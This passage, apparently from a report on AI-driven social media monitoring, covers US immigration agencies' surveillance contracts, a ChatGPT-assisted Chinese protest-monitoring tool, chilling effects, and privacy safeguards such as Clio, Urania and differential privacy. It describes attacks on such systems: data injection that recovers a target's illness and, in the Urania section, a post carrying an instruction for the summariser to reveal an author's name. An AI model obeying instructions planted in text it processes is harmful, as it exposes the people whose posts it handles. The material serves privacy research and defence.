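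That software may be simple. In August 2025, ICE approved a privacy assessment, a document that federal agencies must write before collecting personal information in a new way. YAC News reports that, according to the assessment, all the tools used by the two ICE offices search for "threat-based keywords". If that is accurate, the system is more like the old word lists than a monitor that groups posts by meaning, and it would have the same trouble with ambiguous words, such as "shoot" and "bomb".

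A keyword search can still lead to an individual. Under the same assessment, the Office of Professional Responsibility, which normally investigates misconduct by ICE's own employees, may run separate searches on members of the public it is targeting. The other office, Homeland Security Investigations, is ICE's criminal investigation branch. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the stated purpose as finding "potential threats and dangerous activities" that could disrupt the agency's lawful work.

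ICE has also sought help with a later stage, finding people it already wants to arrest. Its *Lead Development and Open-Source Intelligence / Social Media Contract* (2025), a draft from October 2025, describes a continuing need for analysts to identify and locate immigrants whom the agency considers dangerous. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS solicits investigation and analytical services to support ICE operations* (2025), contractors would combine social media with commercial and police databases to find people's addresses, vehicles and associates. The draft is a request for information from vendors, not a purchase, and it describes no topic tracking because the search starts from a person.

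### Marketing software at the border agency

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which, like ICE, is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), has bought a tool that many companies use to follow their brands. BetaKit's *Hootsuite could receive up to $2.8 million USD for contract* confirmed in January 2026 that CBP was using software from Hootsuite, a Canadian social media company, through the contractor Seneca Strategic Partners. DHS had approved the deal in July 2024 and, by the time of the report, had committed $1.1 million and spent over $454,000.

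The contract includes Talkwalker, a "social listening" product that Hootsuite describes as AI-powered. BetaKit could not establish exactly how CBP uses it, and Hootsuite declined to comment. The agency might use it to follow protests, or for routine work such as tracking complaints about airport queues.

ICE later became a Hootsuite customer. MobileSyrup, citing the Globe and Mail, describes a $95,000 pilot project in September 2025 that internal messages suggested could grow into a contract worth millions. Hootsuite discussed tracking what people were posting about ICE and how they felt about it, including their reactions to enforcement operations in particular cities. Such tracking could help an agency find out why a city had turned against it and where to expect protests.

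Hootsuite had cancelled an earlier ICE contract in 2020 after employees and users objected. This time its chief executive defended the work, provided ICE followed the company's terms of service. Employee pressure can evidently stop a sale, but only if management is willing to lose the money.

### What agents did with the names

ICE was using social media against its critics well before these contracts. According to the Brennan Center, the agency monitored Migrant Justice, a farm workers' group in Vermont, to follow the group's campaigns, locate members for arrest and compile dossiers on their activities and social circles. This is much like what the fictional contractor would do to the picket, though ICE did it without a language model.

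More recent activity is much broader. Talking Points Memo's *REVEALED* summarises an August 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that DHS had sent social media companies hundreds of subpoenas (legal demands for information) to identify the people behind anonymous accounts. The Office of Professional Responsibility had investigated at least 131 incidents of threats or doxxing (publishing someone's private details) between January 2025 and March 2026. YAC News, also citing the Journal, says the office's contractors write daily reports and compile dossiers on the people they flag.

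The Journal's sources linked the larger contract to the rise in subpoenas. Lawyers told the paper that subpoenas rose sharply in September 2025, the month Amivero's order began. Amivero passed the work to Guidehouse, a large consulting firm. The timing suggests a connection, but the new contract can't fully explain the increase, because ICE had been paying for monitoring until two days before the order began. A change in what officials wanted to do with the results could have caused both the larger contract and the extra subpoenas.

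Some targets had made real threats, and courts have convicted some people, but others had said nothing close to a threat. DHS demanded information on 11 Reddit accounts that had criticised federal actions, Reddit objected in every case, and DHS withdrew the demands. The Journal also identified ten people who had resisted attempts to unmask them. Judges upheld grand jury subpoenas in four of their cases, the agency abandoned three, and three were undecided. Nobody had faced charges in these cases by August. People who fight a subpoena probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so these outcomes may not be typical of the hundreds of others.

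In the Reddit cases, DHS needed the company's records to learn who held the accounts, which gave Reddit a chance to refuse. An agency that could identify the account holders from their posts would not have to ask a platform or persuade a judge. There is no public evidence that ICE has used language models to do this.

*UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a New York case that shows what can happen after ICE identifies someone. In June 2026, two ICE agents approached Paigelynn Gonyea, who makes online videos and other content, while she was working at a polling site. She had posted the name of the agent who shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. The agents gave her a written warning and asked her to sign it and delete the post, but she refused. DHS later alleged that she had published the agent's home address, which she denies.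 She has not been charged and has requested the evidence behind the warning.

The second case involves David Streever, who sent a critical email to the then head of ICE. Joffe-Block (2026) reports in *DHS defends investigating agency critics and giving them warning notices* that officials acknowledged agents tracked him to his house, an airport and a hotel to question him about it. Talking Points Memo treats both cases as apparent products of the monitoring programme. But nobody needed monitoring to find an email sent directly to the agency, so Streever's case is better evidence of how ICE responds to critics than of how it finds them.

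DHS denies that it is suppressing speech. It told reporters that the subpoenas came from investigations into threats and doxxing, and that death threats against its officers had risen by 8,000% since Donald Trump returned to office. The department declined to give the annual count when asked, so the claimed 81-fold increase could be a rise from 1 threat to 81 or from 100 to 8,100.

### Chinese listening tools and ChatGPT

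The clearest evidence of a language model in a government-linked monitoring tool comes from outside the United States. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned and named "Peer Review". The users wrote in Chinese, mostly during business hours in mainland China, and seemed to type their requests by hand.

Users asked ChatGPT to write what looked like sales descriptions of the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to these descriptions, the tool collected posts and comments from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit. It looked for discussions of Chinese politics, especially calls to attend human rights demonstrations, and passed its findings to the Chinese authorities. They also had ChatGPT proofread claims that embassies and intelligence agents had received reports on protests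 in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

Another account in the group used ChatGPT to fix code that appeared to run the tool. Most of the model references in the code were to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download, used with Ollama, a program for running such models on one's own computer. OpenAI saw no evidence that its models ran the tool. The group seems to have used ChatGPT mainly for programming and copywriting.

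However, the same group used ChatGPT directly for some surveillance work. It asked the model to read, translate and analyse screenshots of English documents, some of which announced protests for the rights of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. OpenAI could not tell whether the documents were authentic or where the users had found them. The listening tool would extract details of protests automatically, without anyone pasting in each announcement.

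Nobody outside the group has confirmed that the tool worked. OpenAI could not verify the descriptions and did not know whether anyone had deployed the code, and people selling software have a motive to exaggerate their government contacts. The technical claim is easy to believe, though, because small, freely available models were good enough for Joh and colleagues' immigration study, and finding announcements of demonstrations is probably easier than rating hostility.

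In October 2025, OpenAI reported a similar case, involving a social media "probe". The users again asked ChatGPT for help with the design and sales text, but did not use it for the monitoring itself. Both cases came to light because the users relied on an American chatbot for office work. A more careful team could have used a downloaded model for the writing and debugging too, and OpenAI would have seen nothing, so the number of reported cases is a poor guide to how many such tools exist.

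### Whether the monitoring works

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has been testing social media screening for about a decade but has published little evidence of results. In late 2016, US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the part of DHS that decides immigration applications, wrote a brief for the incoming administration on its early pilot programmes. Officials had checked the accounts of people applying for refuge in the United States and found no clear link to security concerns, even for applicants whom other checks had identified as possible threats. In February 2017, the inspector general found that DHS's pilots lacked criteria for measuring performance, so the department could not judge whether they were worth expanding.

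These findings are old, and they concern a different task. Staff in 2016 read many posts by hand, often in languages they didn't know. Today's models could do that part far better, but they wouldn't help if an account contained nothing relevant. Officials in the pilots also already knew whom they were checking, an advantage that general monitoring lacks.

The Brennan Center's *Social Media Monitoring* criticises DHS officials for rarely discussing whether their social media programmes work or what risks they carry, though they often tell Congress how they use social media. ICE similarly asked its contractor for counts of posts reviewed, negative references and threats by type, with trends for each kind of threat, but not for error rates. It also required daily reports even on days with nothing to report. A contractor can meet requirements like these through the volume of its reporting alone.

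The 131 investigations are not enough to judge the monitor either. That would require knowing how many of those incidents it found first, since officers who receive threats often report them, as do platforms and members of the public. It would also require knowing how many people the contractor flagged turned out to be harmless, a number that is likely to be large because real violence is rare. Without these figures, neither the real threats that DHS can cite nor the cases like Gonyea's that its critics can cite show how often the system is right.

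Preventing even one attack on an employee's home could still make the programme worthwhile. That is a reasonable argument for watching for explicit threats against named people, but a much weaker one for counting negative references, because the count doesn't help anyone find the attacker.

### Whether people stop speaking

Mary Ellen Callahan, a former chief privacy officer at DHS, told the Monitor that ICE's programme "chills First Amendment-protected speech", meaning that it discourages people from saying things they have a constitutional right to say. The privacy assessment gives her view some support. YAC News reports that ICE won't notify people directly when it captures their posts, and that they can avoid collection only by not posting or by limiting who can see their posts. Either choice takes them out of the public debate.

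Self-censorship is difficult to measure because unwritten posts leave no trace. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney looked for it in reading habits by comparing monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US internet surveillance in June 2013. Views fell by about a fifth. Reading these articles was legal, and presumably some readers were students or just curious. But this was a single event with worldwide publicity, and other news may have changed interest in terrorism at the same time.

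In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 participants a made-up Facebook post about US airstrikes against the Islamic State and asked whether they would comment on it, share it or like it. Some had first read a reminder that the government monitors online activity. The reminder made participants who considered such surveillance justified less willing to speak when they thought most others disagreed with them. The experiment measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do on a real account.

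Neither study tested anything like a visit from two agents, which is far more alarming than a general reminder. The ICE cases could therefore have a larger effect, at least on people who hear about them. Some people may resist instead. Streever refused to sign his warning and sued, and Gonyea refused to delete her post. But people who give in quietly don't usually talk to journalists, so the public cases will overrepresent those who resist.

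Self-censorship would also make the useful monitors less accurate. If the strikers learned that the bus company was reading their posts, some would move to private chats, and the university team would record a fall in support for the strike even though nobody had changed their mind. Drug users have even more to lose from being identified, so a health department that depends on their posts for early warning of a new drug has good reason to worry about what the police do with the same posts.

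## Reporting only groups: thresholds, redaction and automated privacy checks

The usual way to protect authors in a discourse monitor is to publish results only about groups. The operator counts the posts in each cluster, describes the cluster without naming anyone, and leaves out clusters below the aggregation threshold, which is the minimum number of posts or authors a cluster needs to appear in the results.

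The best documented system of this kind is Clio, which the AI company Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot, Claude. Clio analyzes private conversations instead of public posts, but it embeds, clusters and labels them much as a discourse monitor does. Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to a note on the post that announced it, *Clio* (2024). In the accompanying paper, *Clio* (2024), Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain each step and print the models' instructions, with enough detail for outsiders to rebuild and test the system.

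### Clio's four layers of protection

In the first layer, a small language model summarizes each conversation by answering a question about it, such as what the user wants, in at most two sentences. Its instructions forbid names, locations, phone numbers and any other proper nouns. If a bus driver asked Claude for help because a named manager at a named depot had cut their shifts, the summary might say that the user wanted advice on a dispute about working hours. Clio then embeds and clusters these summaries instead of the conversations.

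The second layer is a pair of thresholds. Clio drops any cluster that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts. In the third layer, a larger model names and describes each remaining cluster, working from a random sample of 50 of its summaries and 50 similar ones from outside it, and again has instructions to leave out private information. Finally, a model reads each name and description and grades it for privacy:

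| Grade | What the text could reveal |
|---|---|
| 1 | An individual or a very small group |
| 2 | A specific organisation, community or institution |
| 3 | A group of a few thousand people |
| 4 | Little, unless the reader has a lot of extra context |
| 5 | Nothing that identifies anyone |

Clio removes anything graded below 3. This standard is strict because it protects small groups as well as individuals. Tamkin and colleagues count a description as private if it points to a business of 15 people or a village of 100. A bus-strike monitor that followed the same rule would have to drop every description that named the depot, which is one of the first things a reader would want to know.

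The grade measures whether a description identifies anyone, regardless of how sensitive the subject is. In one example from the grader's instructions, a discussion of a user's severe suicidal thoughts gets the top grade because nothing in it suggests who the user is. This approach makes sense as long as nobody can link the description to a person by other means.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the layers on 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations received a grade of 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. Almost all the cluster descriptions received a 5, and the rest received a 4. They estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81. At that rate, the strike team could process its 60,000 posts for less than $30.

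The main weakness of this test is that a grading model produced all the results. If the grader misses some kind of private information, the results will show none of it. Tamkin and colleagues checked the grader on 1,237 descriptions, of which 630 contained private information, and it classified 98% correctly. But they made the private examples by inserting fictional details, such as names, addresses and financial information, into clean descriptions. A name is much easier to spot than a set of ordinary facts that together fit only one person.

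They also acknowledge that the layers could fail together. Three of the four depend on a language model following an instruction to leave out or notice private information, so if one model treats a detail as harmless, the next may well do the same. They chose this approach because formal guarantees are hard to apply to free text, and they say that they measured the privacy of the results but did not prove it.

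### What redaction misses

The first layer of Clio is a form of redaction, which means removing identifying details from a text. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested how well that layer works on its own. They gave 100 invented medical conversations to Claude Haiku 3, the model Anthropic had used for the summaries. Gender remained in 53% of the summaries, the illness in 49%, symptoms in 27% and age in 22%.

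These figures are much worse than Anthropic's 1.5%, but the two tests measured different things. Tamkin and colleagues counted summaries that could identify a person or a specific group. Annamalai and colleagues counted any summary that kept a personal detail, and they used only medical conversations, in which such details are the main subject. For example, a summary about a 47-year-old man with lung cancer would identify nobody in a large city, but it could suggest the diagnosis to a coworker who already knew that he was 47 and had been asking Claude about his cough.

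The danger is greater when a description quotes people directly. For *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 synthetic conversations on 24 topics and planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses and unusual phrases in them at a rate of 60%. A program sorted the conversations into 54 clusters and described each one by quoting examples from it. Planted strings appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings leaked, or about 3%, because each description quoted so little. Descriptions like these would therefore expose only a minority of users, but those users would be spread across almost every topic.

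Mehta then applied two safeguards. One withheld every cluster with fewer than 25 conversations, and the other deleted anything in the remaining descriptions that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or planted string. No planted strings leaked after that. The size threshold withheld 22 of the 54 clusters, but these held only about 7% of the planted strings.

Mehta did not test the two safeguards separately, but the deletion probably prevented most of the leaks. All 32 clusters that met the threshold contained planted strings. Only two of the original 52 clusters had not leaked, so if the clusters were the same in both runs, at least 30 of the 32 descriptions would still have leaked with the threshold alone. A threshold limits which clusters the operator describes but does not remove sensitive text from the descriptions.

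The fall to zero is also limited evidence of protection, because the deletion program had patterns for the planted strings themselves. A real operator would not have patterns for every unusual phrase that people might write. The test also counts only exact copies. As Mehta points out, a description that mentioned a developer from a particular town who had posted about a start-up on a particular day would pass, even though it might fit only one person. CanaryBench is therefore useful for catching systems that copy text verbatim, but passing it does not show that a system is safe.

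Mehta's simplest recommendation is to use no quotations and describe each cluster by its characteristic words or general themes. This conflicts with the good practice in topic research of asking the model for a quotation that supports each label, so that somebody can check the label. An operator can do both by keeping the quotations in the working files and leaving them out of the published results.

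### Can a language model judge what is private?

Clio's last layer, a model that grades cluster descriptions for privacy, is supposed to catch whatever the other layers miss. Annamalai and colleagues tested it on 163 descriptions from which they had already recovered a target's illness. None received a 1 or a 2, so Clio would have published them all, and more than half received the top grade. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model than the one in the original system, did no better. The explanations given with the high grades were typically that the descriptions contained no names or places and that age and gender are common information.

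Other evidence suggests that language models are, if anything, too cautious about privacy. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation* (2025) reports that models tended to rate various texts as more sensitive than people did. Many pairs of models also agreed with each other more closely than people did with one another (average agreement among people was 0.54). Smaller models that anyone can download did poorly, which matters for a research team that wants to keep its posts on its own computers.

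The two results are compatible because the tasks are different. To rate sensitivity, a model only has to recognise that an illness is a private matter, which is easy. Clio's grader has to judge whether somebody could connect the illness with a person, which depends on what the reader already knows. A model might give a good grade to a description of the picket that mentions a driver with a daughter at a school on the number 12 route, but the driver's supervisor would recognise her at once. Agreement between models would not reveal this problem, because none of them has the supervisor's information.

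A grader is still worth having because it costs little and will probably catch a username in a label or a private person's full name. But the operator shouldn't treat a good grade as evidence that nobody can identify the author.

### Anthropic's audit and the objection to it

The threats discussed so far come from readers of the published results, but Annamalai and colleagues also considered someone who contributes to the data. In a local copy of Clio, an outsider who could add texts to the data and already knew a few facts about a target identified the target's illness in up to 65% of synthetic cases, compared with 22% for guessing from those facts alone.

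The 65% figure came from a version that ran on Qwen, a Chinese family of models, and contained only about 1,000 conversations. With Anthropic's models, the outsider reached a confident answer in 17% of cases, all of them correct. The figure fell to 2% in a data set of 100,000 conversations, even though the outsider knew more about each target. The larger data set therefore gave much better protection but did not protect everyone.

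Anthropic has begun to share Clio's results with outsiders. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers received only cluster descriptions and counts, and Anthropic's staff read every description before sharing it. The company then published the results.

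Before publishing the results, Anthropic asked a privacy group at Imperial College London to attack them. The group had two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits, and a written list of harms to look for, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). The standard came partly from the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Anthropic interprets the three tests proposed there to mean that the results should contain no combination of details unique to one person, that nobody should be able to match them with information about the same person held elsewhere, and that they should support no specific conclusion about an individual.

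The Imperial group could not identify any user. It did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project, because the cluster's description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy violation, since the project has many unrelated users, but it plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

Annamalai and colleagues do not accept that the audit rules out their attack. The disagreement is mainly about who the attacker might be:

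| Question | Anthropic | Annamalai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who might attack? | An outsider who works from the published results | Also the researchers who take part, or people they know |
| Could someone add conversations to influence the results? | Yes in principle, but the difficulty is far out of proportion to the reward | Yes, and malicious users reportedly send Claude conversations in bulk already |
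| What does the audit show? | The privacy protections held | It does not adequately rule out an attack by someone who adds conversations |

Anthropic has good reasons for its view. It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker would have to add conversations without knowing the dates or the research question. Those conversations would also have to be picked in a random sample from a huge amount of traffic, end up in the right cluster, and pass the automated and human checks. Annamalai and colleagues reply that someone close to a study could know its design in advance, and that audits are most informative when they assume a stronger attacker than seems likely at the time.

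The audit is good evidence about people who only read the results, but it didn't test people who can also add to the data, because the Imperial group received finished clusters. Anthropic's argument about random sampling is fairly strong for Claude but much weaker for a discourse monitor, which often collects every post it can find on a subject. A monitor of the bus strike will run for 12 weeks, and anyone can guess that it will collect posts containing "bus" and "strike".

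Privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines notes in *Research highlight* that experts have known for decades that group-size thresholds are vulnerable to people who can add data. He says it is very easy to overrate improvised protections, and thinks that anyone who calls a system privacy-preserving should at least explain why it doesn't need a provable guarantee. But he accepts that Clio might not need one in practice if its results stay inside a company with good security. The pilot's clusters were published, however, which weakens that defence. Annamalai and colleagues found that Urania, a similar system with a mathematical privacy guarantee, resisted their attack much better.

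### Counting posts or counting people

A threshold can count posts or authors, and the choice matters a great deal for small groups. The strike's depot cluster shows why:

| Rule | Depot cluster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 25 posts | 140 posts | Published |
| At least 25 authors | 22 authors | Withheld |

A rule that only counts posts could let the team publish one person's opinions as a "topic". The most active author in the cluster wrote 40 posts, and this could happen if those posts formed a separate cluster. Mehta's threshold has the same weakness because it counts conversations, as the paper acknowledges. Clio requires a minimum number of both conversations and accounts. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI publishes its own statistics on ChatGPT conversations only when they cover at least 100 users.

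Counting authors is better, but an operator can count only accounts. The 22 accounts in the depot cluster might belong to only 18 people. If one of them opened three more accounts and posted about the depot from each, the cluster would have 25 "authors" and appear on the chart without anyone new joining the discussion.

A cluster can also meet an author threshold when one person wrote a large share of its posts. Suppose three more drivers wrote one post each about the depot. The cluster would have 25 authors and 143 posts, 40 of them (28%) by one author. If a model described the cluster from a random sample of 50 posts, about 14 would come from that author, so the description might reflect that person's plans more than anyone else's. The team could prevent this by giving the model no more than two posts per author.

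Thresholds also hide things that monitoring is meant to find. In the earlier example, the picket grew from 5 posts in week 2 to 28 in week 7. If the team applied a minimum of 25 posts to each week, the picket would first appear in week 7, after five weeks of steady growth. This would be a nuisance for a study of public opinion, but it could be a serious failure for a health agency watching for a new street drug, because the first five posts may be the most useful. Tamkin and colleagues likewise say that Clio is no use for finding rare behaviour, even when a single case could matter a great deal.

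No single minimum number of authors suits every topic. Anthropic's appendix gives the example of an attacker who has narrowed a cluster down to 20 real people. This hardly matters if the subject is swimming, but is much more concerning if it is how to end a romantic relationship. For the strike, a minimum of 25 authors might be more than enough for complaints about fares and far too low for drivers who plan to call in sick. An operator could set a higher minimum for sensitive topics, but someone would have to decide which topics are sensitive before seeing which ones the threshold removes.

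### What two reports reveal together

Two reports can each meet the threshold and still expose one person when compared. Privacy researchers call this differencing. *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026), a summary by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, gives an example. If an employer publishes the combined salaries of all six of its engineers (€550,000) and of the five who work on one team (€480,000), anyone can subtract to learn that the sixth earns €70,000.

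The same thing can happen in the strike. Suppose the monitor finds a cluster about calling in sick on strike days, and the team reports it every day with the number of authors who seem to be planning to do so. On Monday night, one author gets nervous and deletes their account. The team does the decent thing and removes the author's posts from its data before Tuesday's report:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Difference |
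|---|---|---|---|
| Authors in the cluster | 26 | 25 | 1 |
| Posts in the cluster | 91 | 85 | 6 |
| Authors planning to call in sick | 18 | 17 | 1 |

Both reports meet a minimum of 25 authors. But a manager who noticed which account had disappeared, and saw no other change in the cluster, could conclude that its owner wrote six posts about calling in sick and that the monitor classed the owner as planning to do it. The manager can no longer find those posts online, so deleting them would have protected the author if the team had not published the two reports.

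A grading model that reads one description at a time can't detect this, because each report is harmless on its own. Rounding every number to the nearest ten would hide the change here, since both reports would show 30 authors, 90 posts and 20 people planning to call in sick. But a change from 25 authors to 24 would appear as a drop from 30 to 20, and a reader who knew that only one author had left could work out the exact numbers.

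Subtraction can also reveal what a threshold has removed. If the strike team withheld only the depot cluster but published the total of 60,000 posts and the sizes of all the other clusters, a reader could add up those sizes, get 59,860, and learn that the team had withheld a topic with 140 posts. The team could also withhold a second small cluster so that the reader would learn only their combined size, but the report would then omit another topic.

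Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its own data. If a report on a cluster of 100 conversations rates 70% as showing low frustration and 29% as medium, the remaining conversation must have shown high frustration. Anthropic treats this as a harm only if it helps someone learn something about an identifiable person or group. That is reasonable when the conversations are private and nobody outside knows who is in the cluster, but in the strike, a reader may already know most of the people who post about the depot.

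Anthropic also argues that combining several of its studies would not help an attacker much, because each study uses its own random sample from its own period. It says it would reconsider if it ran several studies on one sample or supported research that follows changes over time. A discourse monitor does both, because it reports on much the same authors week after week.

The strike team could get some of this protection by drawing a new random sample of authors for every report. A fall from 26 authors to 25 might then be due to the sampling, so the manager could conclude much less from it. But the sizes of small clusters would vary by chance from one report to the next, so the team would have trouble telling whether a picket was growing.

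### Why public posts are harder to protect

Clio's research results are hard to trace back to people partly because the conversations are private. Outsiders can't search them, and Anthropic says its own staff see only the cluster names and descriptions when they use the tool for research. With public posts, a reader can often check a guess immediately. If a description of the depot cluster mentioned that people were bringing coffee to the gate, anyone could search for "depot", "gate" and "coffee" and might find author 0417's post and real account name within a minute.

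A determined reader, such as the bus company's contractor, can run a copy of the monitor without the threshold and so doesn't need to work backwards from the descriptions. The published chart would still help the contractor by showing that a topic exists and roughly when it peaked. At best, the team can avoid revealing anything that a simple search would not.

Anyone can also easily add to the strike monitor's data by posting about buses, whereas influencing Clio's results requires getting conversations into a random sample of Claude's traffic. Someone might post such messages to expose an author, make a small topic seem large, or push a cluster over the threshold. Ordinary spam can do the last two unintentionally.

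Clio's privacy protections also make its results less accurate, a problem that someone monitoring public posts doesn't have. Anthropic reports that errors in the pilot were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations. Some questions worked well on a public set of chatbot conversations but produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected faulty wording had distorted them. The strike team can check a doubtful cluster by reading its posts, which makes its results more reliable, but checking the depot cluster this way means reading the posts of all 22 people in it.

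The largest difference between readers and operators is that the operator still has the full table, whatever the threshold removes from the chart. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, the same information can be anonymous for one organisation and personal data for another that can identify the people in it. The strike chart might therefore be anonymous for most readers, but the table behind it would still be personal data for the university team.

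Anthropic's own use of Clio shows how easily an operator can remove the protections. According to Tamkin and colleagues, when the company looks for people who break its rules, it runs Clio without the thresholds or the privacy grader and can link the results to individual accounts. In one such investigation, Anthropic used Clio to find a group of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. None of their conversations broke the rules when viewed separately. Anthropic banned the accounts after staff investigated them. This is a sensible use of the tool, and a threshold that hid small groups of accounts would have made it harder.

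For these investigations, Anthropic relies on other restrictions. Only a few authorised staff can see the results, and the company does not ban anyone based on a Clio cluster alone. It also limits how long it keeps data, and Clio does not support analysis by location. The clustering and grading do not enforce these rules, so users have to trust the company to follow them.

People who posted about the bus strike have less protection, because they have no agreement with the university team and most don't know it has their posts.

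## Differential privacy, and the harm to groups that it does not prevent

Thresholds and redaction can fail when a reader knows something the operator didn't plan for, such as which account disappeared between Monday's report and Tuesday's. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the probability of any published result, and it holds whatever the reader already knows. Operators achieve it by adding random noise to what they publish, which makes the results less accurate, especially for small topics. Differential privacy does not protect a group from an accurate figure that makes the group look bad.

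### The definition

Let $M$ be a procedure that turns a set of posts into published results, with some randomness along the way. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two sets of posts that are identical except that one contains an extra post. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $E$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

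Adding or removing one post can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. The factor is about 1.105 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 2.7 when $\varepsilon = 1$ and 148 when $\varepsilon = 5$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. The allowance $\delta$ covers rare results that break the limit, and operators usually make it much smaller than one divided by the number of records. When $\delta$ is zero, the guarantee is called pure.

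The cluster of drivers planning to call in sick shows how noise produces this limit. It had 26 authors on Monday and 25 on Tuesday, after one of them deleted their account. Suppose the team adds a random whole number $k$ to each count, choosing it with probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon|k|}$. The probability of publishing 30 is then proportional to $e^{-4\varepsilon}$ if the true count is 26 and to $e^{-5\varepsilon}$ if it is 25. The ratio is $e^{\varepsilon}$, and for any other published number it is $e^{\varepsilon}$ or $e^{-\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14, so Monday's report might show 31 authors and Tuesday's 38. The manager who subtracts one count from the other learns almost nothing about the missing account, but other readers also learn little about the cluster.

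Two properties make the definition practical. Anything computed from a private result alone is equally private, so a reader can't undo the protection by analysing the report further. Privacy losses also add up, so two reports with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each have a combined $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.2. Operators therefore work with a total privacy budget, which they divide among the results they want to publish.

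### How Urania applies it to text

Adding noise to a number is easy, but a monitor also publishes topic descriptions, and there is no obvious way to add noise to a sentence. In *URANIA*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) present a Google system that avoids this problem by adding all the noise before a model writes anything. They built it for chatbot conversations but say the method could work for other collections of text.

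Like Clio, Urania first summarises each conversation and computes an embedding of the summary. It then runs a private version of k-means, which returns noisy cluster centres but no list of which conversations belong to each cluster, because such a list would depend too heavily on individual conversations. Urania assigns each conversation to its nearest centre but keeps the assignments internal.

Next, Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those whose noisy size falls below a cut-off. Without the noise, a reader could conclude that a published cluster had reached the cut-off, perhaps because of one person. The noise means that a cluster near the cut-off may appear or disappear by chance. Even an empty cluster can occasionally pass, and Urania then gives it random keywords to hide that it is empty, so a published topic may not describe anything in the data.

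The system samples conversations from each remaining cluster and has a model choose up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. It counts how often the model chose each keyword, adds enough noise to the counts to hide one conversation's five choices, and keeps the most frequent keywords. A model then writes a title and a two-sentence description from those keywords alone.

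Liu and colleagues prove that the whole procedure is $(\varepsilon_c + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{hist}} + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{size}},\ \delta_c)$-differentially private, where $\varepsilon_c$, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{hist}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{size}}$ are the privacy budgets for the cluster centres, keyword counts and cluster sizes. The keyword counts use $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{hist}}$ only once, however many clusters there are, because each conversation belongs to only one cluster.

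This guarantee does not depend on the model working correctly. Suppose someone posts about the strike and adds an instruction telling the model to reveal author 0417's name. In a system like Clio, the model might follow the instruction, and the name could reach the published description unless a later check caught it. In a Urania-style monitor, the post can at most make the model choose the wrong five keywords. The name isn't on the list the model chooses from, and the noise covers a change of five votes. The model that writes the description could still invent something false, but this would be just as likely if 0417 had never posted.

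The proof assumes that the posts influence the results only through the steps it accounts for. If the keyword list came directly from the strike posts, a rare word on it could expose someone, so Liu and colleagues build the list either from public data or with a private selection method. A model trained on the posts could also repeat one, and adding noise to the keyword counts would not prevent that.

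### What the noise costs

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified, non-private version of Clio on a public collection of chatbot conversations. The table shows what share of the non-private version's topics Urania also found. The total $\varepsilon$ includes 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

| Setting | Total ε | Largest factor for one conversation | Topics also found |
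|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | No limit | 90.7% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 24 million | 72.3% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 1.2 million | 46.1% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | About 3,000 | 27.1% |
| High privacy | 5 | 148 | 7.8% |

Even the setting labelled "high privacy" allows a factor of 148, a weak guarantee, and it loses more than nine topics in ten. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to 300 at the strictest. Liu and colleagues blame the private clustering step, which placed many centres far from any conversations. They suspect it leaves out certain types of conversation but could not tell which.

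Urania does better on other measures, but these are less convincing. A language model picked Urania's summaries over the non-private ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but when it scored them separately, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so it was mostly choosing between two bad summaries. Urania's keywords also lose detail. For a conversation in which a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the non-private title was "Russian Language Support and Communication" and Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Similarly, a strike monitor without "depot" on its keyword list might describe the picket as "Public Transport and Employment".

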